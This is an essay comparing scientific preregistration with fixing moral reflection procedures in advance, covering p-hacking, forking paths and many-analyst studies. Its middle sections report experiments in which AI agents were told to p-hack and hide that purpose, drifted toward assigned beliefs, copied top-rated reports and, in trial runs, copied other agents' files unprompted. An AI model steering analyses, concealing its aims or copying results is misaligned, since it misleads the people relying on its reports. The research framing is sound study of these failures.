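# Scientific preregistration as a model for fixing moral reflection procedures in advance

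## What a preregistration fixes, and what a plan for moral reflection would fix

Preregistration means writing down a study's hypotheses and methods, and filing a dated, unalterable copy, before anyone sees the results. Editors of leading medical journals have required a version of it since 2005, and psychologists took it up in the 2010s. Analysing data involves many choices, and a researcher who already knows which choice gives the more welcome answer will find it hard to choose fairly.

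People who examine their own moral views may be in the same position. Some proposals for guiding advanced AI would have people reflect on what they value, with AI doing part of the work, and then act on the conclusion. Before starting, people could write a reflection plan, a dated commitment to one way of reflecting, made before they know where it leads. Whether such a plan could do for moral reflection what a preregistration does for an experiment depends first on what each one fixes.

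### How a study becomes a claim

Suppose a psychologist wonders whether people remember less when they have more to hold in mind. She turns the question into a hypothesis about something she can measure, recruits participants, shows them displays with few or many items and records what they recall. She then cleans the data, for instance by dropping people who quit halfway, runs a statistical test and writes an article. Reviewers read it, an editor accepts it, and other people cite the claim. Readers see the test she reported but not any that she ran and left out.

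The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a result at least as far from the expected one as the result observed. In symbols, p = P(T ≥ t | H₀), where H₀ is the null hypothesis, T measures the discrepancy and t is its value in the actual data. For example, 20 people might each try both displays. If the number of items made no difference, each person would be equally likely to do worse on either display, and the tally would behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin. If 15 of the 20 do worse on the crowded display, then p = 0.041, because a split of 15 to 5 or wider, in either direction, comes up in about 4.1% of runs of 20 tosses. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less.

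*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a 2016 guide to misreadings of statistical results, explains that a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.041 therefore does not mean there is a 4.1% chance that the number of items makes no difference.

The 5% threshold is a property of a rule that researchers apply many times. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, trace this idea to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, who wanted a decision rule that would limit errors in the long run. A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result where the null hypothesis is true. Over many studies of effects that do not exist, a researcher who claims an effect whenever p ≤ 0.05 will make a false claim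 about 5% of the time. The share of her claims that are false can be much higher. If she tests 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true, and her studies detect a true effect 80% of the time, she gets 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of her significant results are wrong. The 5% rate itself holds only if she would have run the same test whatever the data had looked like.

### The items one by one

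The nonprofit Center for Open Science runs the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free platform where researchers file preregistrations on standard forms. The first item on one short form, the *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*, is whether any data exist yet. The answer "Yes" is discouraged, and "It's complicated" is also an option.

A preregistration next states the hypothesis. Schubert and colleagues use an imaginary memory study to contrast vague and precise wording. "We expected that the high-load condition would affect working memory" is vague, because an improvement would also support it. The precise version predicts lower recall accuracy and longer reaction times under high load. The measures also need to be specified precisely, since "memory" could mean accuracy or speed, and a researcher who has measured both can emphasize whichever came out better.

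The researcher states the sample size or a rule for determining it. On the AsPredicted form, she must be exact but doesn't have to justify her choice. In the imaginary study, 52 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the researchers recruit 60 to allow for dropouts. Exactness matters because someone who keeps checking the data and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will get false positives far more often than 5% of the time. Researchers may still check the data early if they plan those checks in advance and correct for them.

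Researchers can exercise a lot of discretion unnoticed when they exclude data. "We excluded extreme results" could cover almost anything. In the precise version, they exclude the five people who withdrew and any reaction time more than three standard deviations from the average for its condition, which removes 2.5% of trials.

On the longer form, *OSF Pre-registration*, the researcher also names the statistical model and states whether each test is one-tailed, counting effects in only one direction, or two-tailed, counting effects in both. A result with p = 0.08 on a two-tailed test has p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test in the direction of the effect. A researcher who picks the direction after seeing the data therefore has a false-positive rate of 10% while reporting 5%. The decision rule, which the form lists under "inference criteria", sets the cut-off for significance and any correction for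 testing several hypotheses at once. The test, the decision rule, the exclusions and the handling of missing data together make up the analysis plan.

Last, a preregistration needs a timestamp. The American Psychological Association's guide *Preregistration* specifies a read-only, time-stamped repository. The date has to precede the data, and that is harder to enforce than it sounds. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, took each trial's start date from the manuscript rather than the registry, because authors who register late sometimes change the registry's start date to hide it. Of 72 authors who had registered trials late and answered the journal's question about timing, 60 wrongly stated that they had registered in time.

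A researcher who preregisters can still analyze the data in other ways. Under the rules in OSF's help article *Preregistration*, she must report every planned analysis, label the unplanned ones and document any deviation from the plan. Preregistrations also differ in how much they fix. Hilda Bastian, in PLOS's *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* (2024), notes that they range from a few lines in a trial registry to a full plan that reviewers have vetted. A few lines let others notice that a trial's results were never published, but do little to limit how researchers analyze the data.

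### Where the practice came from

Medicine was the first field to require registration. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would publish a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it by the day the first participant enrolled. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* reports that a 2007 US law gives certain trials up to 21 days after the first enrolment to register.

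Parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic abilities and have long faced charges of selective reporting, adopted preregistration earlier on a small scale. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes a scheme that Martin Johnson started at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. It was a forerunner of today's Registered Report, in which a journal accepts the plan before the data exist. In 2012 the University of Edinburgh's parapsychology unit opened a study registry, which Watt and Kennedy modelled on the standards for clinical trials (*Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry*, 2015). According to *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026), the registry's administrators review every confirmatory plan for gaps and ambiguities, and researchers cannot change or withdraw a plan once testing has begun.

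Psychology took up preregistration after 2011, again partly because of parapsychology. That year, Daryl Bem published experiments in a leading psychology journal that seemed to show people sensing the future. Critics noticed that his methods looked much like those of other psychologists, which cast doubt on their results too. *False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations and two real experiments to show that flexible data collection and analysis push the true false-positive rate far above the nominal 5%. Preregistered psychology studies began to appear on OSF in 2012, and the platform has since passed 100,000 registrations.

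### Why anyone would fix a moral reflection in advance

One motive comes from a theory of value that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would take a favourable attitude to it after some idealization procedure, such as gaining full information, losing her biases or making her views consistent. Someone who wants to raise average happiness, for example, might abandon that aim after working through its odder implications. If she would, the view implies that she is mistaken now by her own standards. The "because" is demanding, since it means that the procedure's result makes the thing valuable for her, rather than revealing value that was already there, as a thermometer reveals a fever.

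Lukas Gloor develops the idea in more detail in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He defines a person's idealized values as what she would value if she were "perfectly wise and informed", and a reflection procedure as the process for reaching them. The procedure has two parts, an environment (the tools and company available to her) and a strategy (how she uses them). His favourite environment is a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser, who answers questions and sets up simulated experiments, such as finding out what a copy of her would believe had she read the same philosophers in another order. At the end she gives the AI a precise statement of her values. Gloor doubts that there are objective moral truths, but he thinks people who believe in them also have reason to reflect this way, since idealized values are their best hope of tracking such truths.

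Other writers would give AI a larger role. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to argument, once those AIs have met conditions including strong evidence of alignment and a record of good decisions on smaller matters. The same writer's *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI-assisted reflection could at some point achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in 1,000. Rivelli (2025) proposes five criteria of legitimacy and a workflow for governing bodies that use AI in ethical deliberation.

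All of these procedures leave many choices open. Gloor's list of judgment calls includes who else takes part, the order in which arguments arrive and how the adviser words things. The person reflecting also decides when to stop. If she dislikes where the reflection is heading, she can use any of these choices to steer it, for example by adding a round, rewording a question or changing advisers. She can do this without being cynical, just as a psychologist can when dropping an awkward participant. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to dismiss the result outright: if an AI tells them that morality requires something they dislike, they will mostly not believe it or not care. Committing to the procedure first would make both the steering and the dismissal visible. It would also let people who disagree accept the rules as fair before any of them knows whom the result will favour.

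Such a commitment fixes the procedure and leaves the values open. Bentham's Bulldog insists that AIs must not lock in whatever they value at the time, and a plan for one round of reflection allows another later. Philosophers dispute whether any one procedure deserves this kind of authority.

### A foundation writes a reflection plan

In an invented case, a foundation gives away $40 million a year, 90% of it to human health and 10% to animal welfare. Its trustees disagree about the split and no longer persuade each other. They agree to let a panel, with an AI model as adviser, decide how to weigh the two causes, and they write the plan before the panel meets.

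| What the plan fixes | The foundation's entry | Nearest counterpart in a preregistration |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What share of the budget should go to animal welfare over the next three years? | Research question |
| Participants | Five trustees, two moral philosophers, a veterinarian and a public-health doctor, with no substitutes | Sample and exclusions |
| AI model and version | One named model in one dated version, with its settings | Measuring instrument and software version |
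| Prompts | The full text of every standing instruction to the model | Wording of the study materials |
| Arguments and their order | Twelve written arguments, six for each cause, in a random order for each member | Experimental conditions and randomization |
| Number of rounds | At most four, each ending in a private vote | Sample size and planned early looks |
| Voting rule | Each member names a percentage, and the median is the result | Statistical test |
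| Stopping rule | Stop early if no member moves by more than two points between rounds | Stopping rule |
| How far the result binds | The board adopts the median for three years, but never below 5% or above 50% | Decision rule |

The timestamp carries over untouched. OSF takes preregistrations from any field, and the foundation could lodge its plan there before the first meeting.

Some of the other matches are loose. Participants in an experiment supply data and the researcher interprets it, whereas the nine panel members do both at once. The AI model is also only loosely comparable to a research instrument. Schubert and colleagues want authors to report the version of their statistics software so that others can repeat the calculation, and the foundation should record its model's version for the same reason. But the model, unlike a statistics package, generates its own wording. Gloor expects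 that even an adviser built to be neutral would have leeway in its reasoning that affects what it recommends and how it words its advice, so the entry for prompts narrows the model's influence without removing it.

Other parts of a preregistration have no counterpart in the plan for moral reflection. The plan has no hypothesis, since the panel can do its work without predicting its own answer, and it has no null hypothesis either. There is also nothing outside the panel to check the votes against, whereas in the memory study researchers can check whether each participant's recall is right by comparing it with the display.

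Above all, the foundation has no known error rate. The psychologist can calculate that a split of 15 to 5 or wider turns up 4.1% of the time when the number of items makes no difference, because she can describe exactly what the data would look like in that case. To do the same, the foundation would need to know under what circumstances moving from 10% to 25% is a mistake, and how often this panel, under these rules, would vote for the move anyway. It knows neither, but it could convene several panels under the same plan and compare their medians. Gloor would regard a wide spread as a sign that the values in question are under-defined. A narrow spread would show that the procedure is repeatable, though the panels could all be making the same mistake.

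## How choices made during an analysis change its conclusion

When a researcher can choose among several tests after seeing the data, her false-positive rate rises above 5%. The increase depends on how many tests she can choose from and how closely their results are related.

### The arithmetic of several tests

Suppose there is no effect to find, and a researcher runs m independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of α. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. Since the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all m tests avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

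1 − (1 − α)^m

If a researcher runs five independent tests on pure noise at α = 0.05, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^5 = 0.226, or about 23%. With 14 tests, it is 1 − 0.95^14 = 0.512, or about 51%.

Tests on the same data are rarely independent. If a psychologist measures recall accuracy and reaction time in the same people, someone who slept badly will probably do worse on both. When chance makes one measure look significant, it will often do the same to the other, so the false positives are concentrated in fewer studies. If the two measures were identical, the second test would add no risk and the rate would stay at 5%. For tests that tend to produce false positives together, the true rate lies between α and the figure from the formula.

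### Four ordinary choices

In *False-positive psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn estimated how often choices that psychologists routinely made would produce false positives. They simulated experiments with no effect, starting with two groups of 20 people whose scores all came from the same random distribution. They then made one or more of four such choices and counted how often at least one of the resulting analyses was significant at the 5% level. Each estimate is based on 15,000 simulated samples.

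| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome: two measures, correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size: test at 20 per group, then add 10 per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Gender: ignore it, control for it or look for an interaction with it | 11.7% |
| Conditions: run three, then compare any two or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
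| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

In the outcomes example, the researcher runs three tests. If they were independent, she would get at least one false positive 14.3% of the time, but because they are correlated, she gets one 9.5% of the time.

The combined figure is so high because the choices multiply. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four uses of the conditions allow as many as 72 different analyses of one experiment. Most of these analyses are similar to each other, so the rate is about what 18 independent tests would produce, well below the 97.5% that the formula gives for 72.

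None of these choices looks like cheating, and often there is no standard practice to violate. When Simmons and colleagues reviewed roughly 30 articles in one journal, they found that some researchers excluded reaction times faster than 100 milliseconds, while others used cut-offs of 150, 200 or 300. Any of these cut-offs can be defended, and a researcher who wants a particular result will find it easy to believe that the cut-off producing it is the right one.

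They also ran a real experiment to show how persuasive the results of such choices can be. According to the short version of their report, 20 students listened to one of two songs, and those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard the other (p = 0.040). Everything in that version was true, but it left out that 34 students took part, some of them heard a third song, and the researchers asked about a dozen questions and checked the results after every ten or so participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

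According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many later articles cited the paper to suggest that a large share of published psychology may be false. The simulation alone can't support that, because the 60.7% applies to a researcher who makes full use of all four freedoms when studying an effect that does not exist. The simulation doesn't estimate how many researchers do this or how many of the effects they study are real.

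### A single analysis can have the same problem

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that choices made during an analysis can change its conclusion even when researchers run only one analysis, as many do.

Their argument starts from the fact that a p-value depends on datasets the researcher might have got but didn't. To calculate it, she has to know what she would have done with those datasets. If different data would have led her to exclude different people or compare different groups, then her procedure includes those responses, and the p-value she reports was calculated for a simpler procedure that she wasn't following.

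Gelman and Loken write y for the data, φ for the set of analytic choices and T for the test result. A researcher who preregisters fixes φ first and then computes T(y; φ). One who fishes computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken describe a third researcher, who computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), where her choices depend on the data. They think researchers usually do this, and that researchers misunderstand the criticism because they take it as an accusation of fishing.

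Choosing a single test after seeing the data can produce as many false positives as fishing. Suppose a study includes equal numbers of men and women, equally variable, with no effect in either group. The researcher sees from the averages that the difference is larger among the women, thinks of a good reason why women should respond more strongly, and tests only them. Because she tests the larger difference, her result is significant exactly when at least one of two separate tests would have been. Her false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if she had run both tests and hidden the worse one.

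Real hypotheses leave researchers many choices about how to test them. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. She could count an effect found only in men as support, because men might be more ideological, or an effect found only in women, because women might be more sensitive to context. She also has to decide which scores on a seven-point party identification scale count as Democrat and how to treat independents.

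The choice can be as routine as dropping a question from a questionnaire because it fits poorly with the other questions in that sample, an example from Rubin's 2017 paper on the garden of forking paths. Gelman and Loken found a similar case in a published study, which reported that the link between men's arm circumference and their opposition to redistributing wealth was stronger among men of high social status. In the American data, the result was not significant on the scale used in Denmark, but it became significant after the researchers removed two items that correlated weakly with the rest. Gelman and Loken allow that this decision may make perfect sense, but they argue that the p-value cannot be taken at face value because the decision depended on the data.

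Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who reports a p-value has already made a claim about what they would have done with data they never saw. They admit that criticizing researchers on this point looks unfair, since nobody knows what those researchers would have done. Daryl Bem defended his experiments on sensing the future by saying that his hypothesis, that people could anticipate the position of erotic images, came from earlier research and not from exploring the data. Gelman and Loken are willing to believe him, but they answer that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. If people had done worse than chance on the erotic images, that could have counted as support too, since arousal might interfere with the ability. They add that having many possible analyses would not be a big problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements.

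Suppose the plan for the foundation's panel let members decide as they went along whether to hold another round, and they would have asked for one after a vote to give animals more but not after a vote to give them less. The outcome would then be biased towards human health to some degree, even if the panel held only one round, followed every rule and never considered doing anything else.

### The same data in many hands

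Gelman and Loken's argument is about analyses that nobody ran. A many-analyst study carries out some of them by having independent teams answer the same question from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

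Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state, and the teams disagreed even on whether immigration increased or reduced that support. Gao and Xiao (2026) cite this result in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, alongside a finance study in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses about markets. The variation between those 164 teams' results was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within any single team's analysis.

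It is less clear whether analysts' beliefs drive the disagreement. In the soccer study, Silberzahn and colleagues found that prior beliefs, expertise and the rated quality of the analysis did not readily explain the differences. In the immigration study, Breznau and colleagues found only a weak link with prior beliefs. But Borjas and Breznau (2026) re-examined that study and found that researchers' conclusions did match their views. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) puts the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams at 0.028. This means that when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, the two groups' estimates of the change in support for welfare differ by 2.8 percentage points on average.

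The findings may be easier to reconcile than they look. Miao and colleagues compare only the 42 teams with a marked stance, which makes a difference easier to detect. They also classify a team as anti-immigration if it strongly believed beforehand that immigration erodes support for welfare, though a person can believe that and still favour open borders. Either way, the soccer study shows that analysts can disagree widely without an obvious motive.

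### Steering an AI analyst

Many-analyst studies with human teams mostly record each team's conclusion, not the steps that led to it, and experimenters can't assign scientists their beliefs. With AI agents, which are programs built on language models that write and run their own code, experimenters can record the steps and assign the beliefs.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 such analyses. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and had to decide whether the data supported the hypothesis. One dataset was the soccer data. Another came from a randomized trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and the third from American election surveys. The agents worked under one of five personas, each set by its prompt:

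- a sceptic, told that the hypothesis was probably false;
- a neutral analyst;
- a believer, told to assume that the hypothesis was true but to keep to sound practice;
- a confirmation seeker, told to search exhaustively for the most supportive analysis it could defend;
- a strong confirmation seeker, also told to maximize the evidence by whatever means and to keep the purpose of the exercise out of its report.

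Agents told to p-hack (the strong confirmation seekers) declared the hypothesis supported far more often than agents told to doubt (the sceptics). The difference was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. It was modest between the sceptics and the believers, which differed only in what they expected to find.

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief alone could change an analysis's conclusion. They gave each agent one paragraph stating a view, such as that immigration laws should be much tougher and that immigration tends to weaken support for redistribution. Every agent then received the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. Twenty agents took each side on each of four questions,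 about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

On immigration, the two sides' reported estimates differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the gap between the human teams. Opposed beliefs also led to different conclusions on the other three questions. The experimenters then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still reached opposing conclusions, and the gap of 0.008 between them could only have come from the agents' choices.

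The agents logged every model, so Miao and colleagues could see where the bias entered. The two sides got almost identical results in the first round. The gap between them then widened each round, as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. It widened again when the agents chose their main findings, which tended to be closer to their assigned beliefs than the average model from their final round. Both exploration and selection contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

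Much of the exploration concerned how to measure immigration. Models that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while models that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents were more likely to use arrivals and less likely to use residents. The agents' notes show how such drift can look reasonable at every step. Two agents with opposite beliefs fitted a simple model and got much the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the estimate, and decided to adjust for them. That is a respectable reason to adjust, and across all the models this adjustment made a positive result slightly less likely, so it was not a reliable way to get the answer the agent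 favoured. But the agent had put an unwelcome result through a test that the other agent did not think necessary.

Miao and colleagues found that a belief alone changed the results substantially, while Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect. This may be because Miao's agents had to fit 100 models and were reminded to recall their perspective in each round, while Bertran's agents carried out one analysis without that reminder. The two sides in Miao's experiment also started with similar results, so a belief may have little effect on a first analysis and much more on a long search.

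### What reviewers can see

Of the 160 analyses that Miao's agents reported, 137 (86%) passed review by a different AI model, which looked for any error serious enough to make the result untrustworthy. The two sides passed at similar rates. The overall rate is somewhat inflated because another agent had already checked each analysis and repaired faults in its statistics. Human experts were a little stricter: three people with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three found no major error in 31 of them (78%). The experts did not agree closely with one another, scoring 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

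A reviewer may be right to approve two analyses that contradict each other. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 models of the immigration question that had passed review, including some from agents with no stated belief. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest gave a positive one. The reviewers saw only a summary of the one analysis an agent had chosen, so they could judge whether that analysis was sound but not whether the agent had passed over 99 others.

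Bertran's AI auditor had more information because it read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 53% of the confirmation seekers' runs and 57% of the strong confirmation seekers', compared with 21% to 23% for the other personas. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them. Access to the full transcripts probably helped the auditor, but its job was also easier because agents told to search for support leave plenty of evidence that they did.

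Review can also fail to bring analysts' estimates closer together. Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked them how six features of the market had changed. The agents disagreed, often because a question had two reasonable readings. For example, agents who measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those who measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6%. Two AI reviewers then criticized each report in writing, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across the six questions, 28% of the estimates moved toward the middle of the group and 36% moved away from it.

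### Agreement by copying

In the last stage of the experiment, Gao and Xiao showed every agent the five highest-rated reports and asked for another revision. The spread of estimates then fell by 80% to 99% among agents who ended up using the same kind of measure.

Such a fall could mean that the agents had recognized better work. On the question of market efficiency, 71% of the agents who had used one standard measure switched to the one in the top-rated reports, which could be learning. The changes on trading volume are harder to explain as learning, because 87% of the agents who had counted dollars switched to counting shares, and 68% of those who had counted shares switched to counting dollars. If one measure had been better, most of the switching should have been toward it. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were agreeing on whom to copy, and suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language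 models to go along with what they are shown. In trial runs, before the experimenters isolated the agents from each other, some found other agents' files and copied the results without being prompted.

Agents that never see each other's work may still agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on one Claude model chose the same type of measure, while all the agents on another Claude model chose a different type. All 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line, but 58% of the human teams in the finance study had used a method that no agent tried. The wording of the agents' instructions may explain part of that difference.

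Newer models have since overtaken those used in all three experiments. Bertran and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. Miao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and repeated the immigration experiment with GPT-5.4, with similar results. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and checked the first stage with two of OpenAI's Codex models. In the same paper, they report later work on published studies using newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those models agreed where textbooks settle which statistical method to use, but disagreed where several methods were defensible. More capable models may make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't resolve disagreements between analyses that contain no mistakes.

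### An AI adviser in a moral reflection

These experiments are about statistics, and applying their results to moral argument requires a further inference. The problem may be worse in moral argument, because an analyst who fits a new model gets a number she did not choose and may not like, while an adviser asked to develop an objection can nearly always do so.

Suppose one of the foundation's trustees already believes the money should go to human health. When she reads an argument that chickens suffer more than people assume, she asks the AI adviser for the best objection, gets a good one, and asks the adviser to develop it further. When she reads an argument for spending more on clinics, she asks only for an explanation. Each answer is accurate and fair to her question. A philosopher who checked the answers one at a time would pass them all, as Miao's reviewers passed most of the analyses,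 because the bias lies in the questions she did not ask. The foundation's plan fixes the model's standing instructions but not what members type to it, and a small bias can grow over four rounds.

The foundation could give its reviewers the complete log of each member's exchanges, which would put them closer to the position of Bertran's auditor. It could also require every member to ask the adviser the same questions about all twelve arguments. Before the panel meets, it could copy Miao's design by giving the whole set of arguments to two advisers, one briefed to favour animals and the other to favour people. If the two reached very different conclusions, the trustees would know that an adviser's briefing can greatly change how the arguments are assessed. An analysis in Miao's experiment cost about $1.68, so expense is unlikely to be the obstacle.

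If the trustees consult five AI models and all five recommend 20% for animal welfare, their agreement is evidence only if none of them had seen the others' answers, and it is weaker evidence if the five are copies of one model. The same applies to the panel's human members. Their votes are private, but the plan does not say whether they learn the result of one round before the next begins. If they do, some may move toward the median just because it is the median. Once they have, they will stop moving, and the process will end as if the matter were settled, because the plan's stopping rule applies when no member shifts by more than two points.

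## Shifting standards in moral judgment, and the effect of committing to them first

Just as an analyst who wants a particular answer can change the test, someone thinking through a moral question can change the standards she judges by. The order in which she sees the cases can also change her standards. Psychologists have measured both effects in people, and other researchers have found that AI models' moral judgments are unstable too. A few researchers have tested a remedy: having people commit to their standards before they see what those standards favour.

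### The order of the cases

Philosophers often test a moral principle against imagined cases. In the most famous pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the second, he can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Many people approve of turning the trolley but not of pushing the man. One justification for this is the doctrine of double effect, under which causing a death can be permissible as a side effect of saving others but not as the means of saving them.

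Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. People who read the footbridge case first judged the bystander at the switch more harshly, so they were more likely to judge the two cases alike. Order affected the philosophers about as much as the other groups. The philosophers' later answers about general principles, including double effect, also depended substantially on the order in which they had read the cases.

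In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), the same researchers looked for philosophers who could resist the effect. They made some pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but this did not help. Philosophers who called themselves experts on the issue, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it, did no better. The philosophers also chose differently between a safe and a risky way to fight a disease when the same outcomes were described as deaths rather than as lives saved.

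Order effects are useful evidence because people can recognize the mistake without agreeing on the right answer. Nobody thinks that reading about the footbridge first is a reason to reject double effect. The effects also matter for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. Someone who considers the footbridge first may become stricter about the switch, while someone who considers the switch first may adopt a principle that separates the two cases. Both can end up with consistent views, so neither would find anything wrong by checking only her own views.

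This differs from the forking paths that Gelman and Loken describe, in which a researcher's choices respond to her data. An arbitrary order makes a conclusion partly accidental. Someone can use the order to steer the conclusion only if they choose it and can guess its effect. The philosophers were also answering a short survey, whereas people who spend weeks on a question can return to the early cases after reading the later ones. We don't know whether that would remove the effect, though the failure of the pause is not encouraging.

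### Reweighing the criteria

People can also keep the same list of criteria and change how much each one counts. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for a job in a stereotypically male field. One applicant had more education and the other had more experience. Participants tended to favour the man whichever advantage he had, and they justified the choice by giving that advantage more weight. Participants reweighted criteria in a similar way when choosing between college applicants who differed by race.

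Each of these decisions looks reasonable on its own, since education and experience are both good reasons to hire someone. The bias appears only when experimenters swap the applicants' qualifications and compare the groups. A person who makes a single decision never sees that comparison, so she can sincerely believe she chose on merit.

One of the foundation's trustees could do the same. Suppose she prefers health charities, which have better trials behind them. She may decide that strength of evidence should count most. If the better trials had been for the animal charities, she might have said that depth of need matters more than evidence. The other trustees would hear only her argument for evidence, which is a good one.

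### AI models change their answers too

Small changes in wording can alter an AI adviser's moral judgments, even though it can apply the same instructions to every case. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated earlier tests of language models on moral dilemmas while varying how they presented the options. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the answers. They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral preferences did not hold up.

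*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with samples of Americans. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, however the question was phrased. A model could therefore advise against an action when asked whether to take it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. The human participants did not show this tendency, and they favoured inaction less strongly than the models did. Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may not share these faults, so anyone who wants to rely on a current model would have to test it.

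*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far such choices can move a result when combined. Its example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. People first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres usually guess a greater length than people first asked about 1,000. The standard index divides the gap between the two groups' typical guesses by the gap between the anchors. If the groups guess 4,000 and 2,000 kilometres, the index is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. Zero means no anchoring, and a negative value means the guesses moved away from the anchor. Human studies typically give values from 0.3 to 0.6.

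Vaccaro crossed nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This produced 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could defend. The anchoring index was below 0 in some versions and above 1 in others, so a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. She could also pick three models from different companies that all showed the effect and report only those, which would sound like a check on robustness.

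The simulation does not estimate how often researchers do this, and Vaccaro takes no position on whether models are prone to anchoring. Part of the spread may reflect real differences between models or questions, in which case there would be no single right answer. But the foundation would face the same difficulty if it asked what "AI" recommends. Anchoring could also affect its adviser directly, because a prompt that mentions the current 10% share for animals supplies an anchor.

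### Counting the foundation's paths

Vaccaro also lists 31 choices open to a researcher who experiments on AI agents, in seven groups: the agent, its tools and surroundings, the prompts, the design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. Many have close counterparts in a moral reflection that uses an AI adviser. The table gives a few defensible options for each of seven choices that the foundation's trustees would face.

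| Choice | Options | Does the foundation's plan settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any of five leading models | Yes |
| Standing instructions | Summarize neutrally, argue each side in turn, or question the member (3) | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Ask for the share for animals, or the share for people (2) | Yes |
| Order of the arguments | Animals first, people first, or alternating (3) | Yes, by drawing a random order |
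| Memory | The adviser remembers earlier rounds, or starts afresh (2) | Only if memory counts as one of the model's settings |
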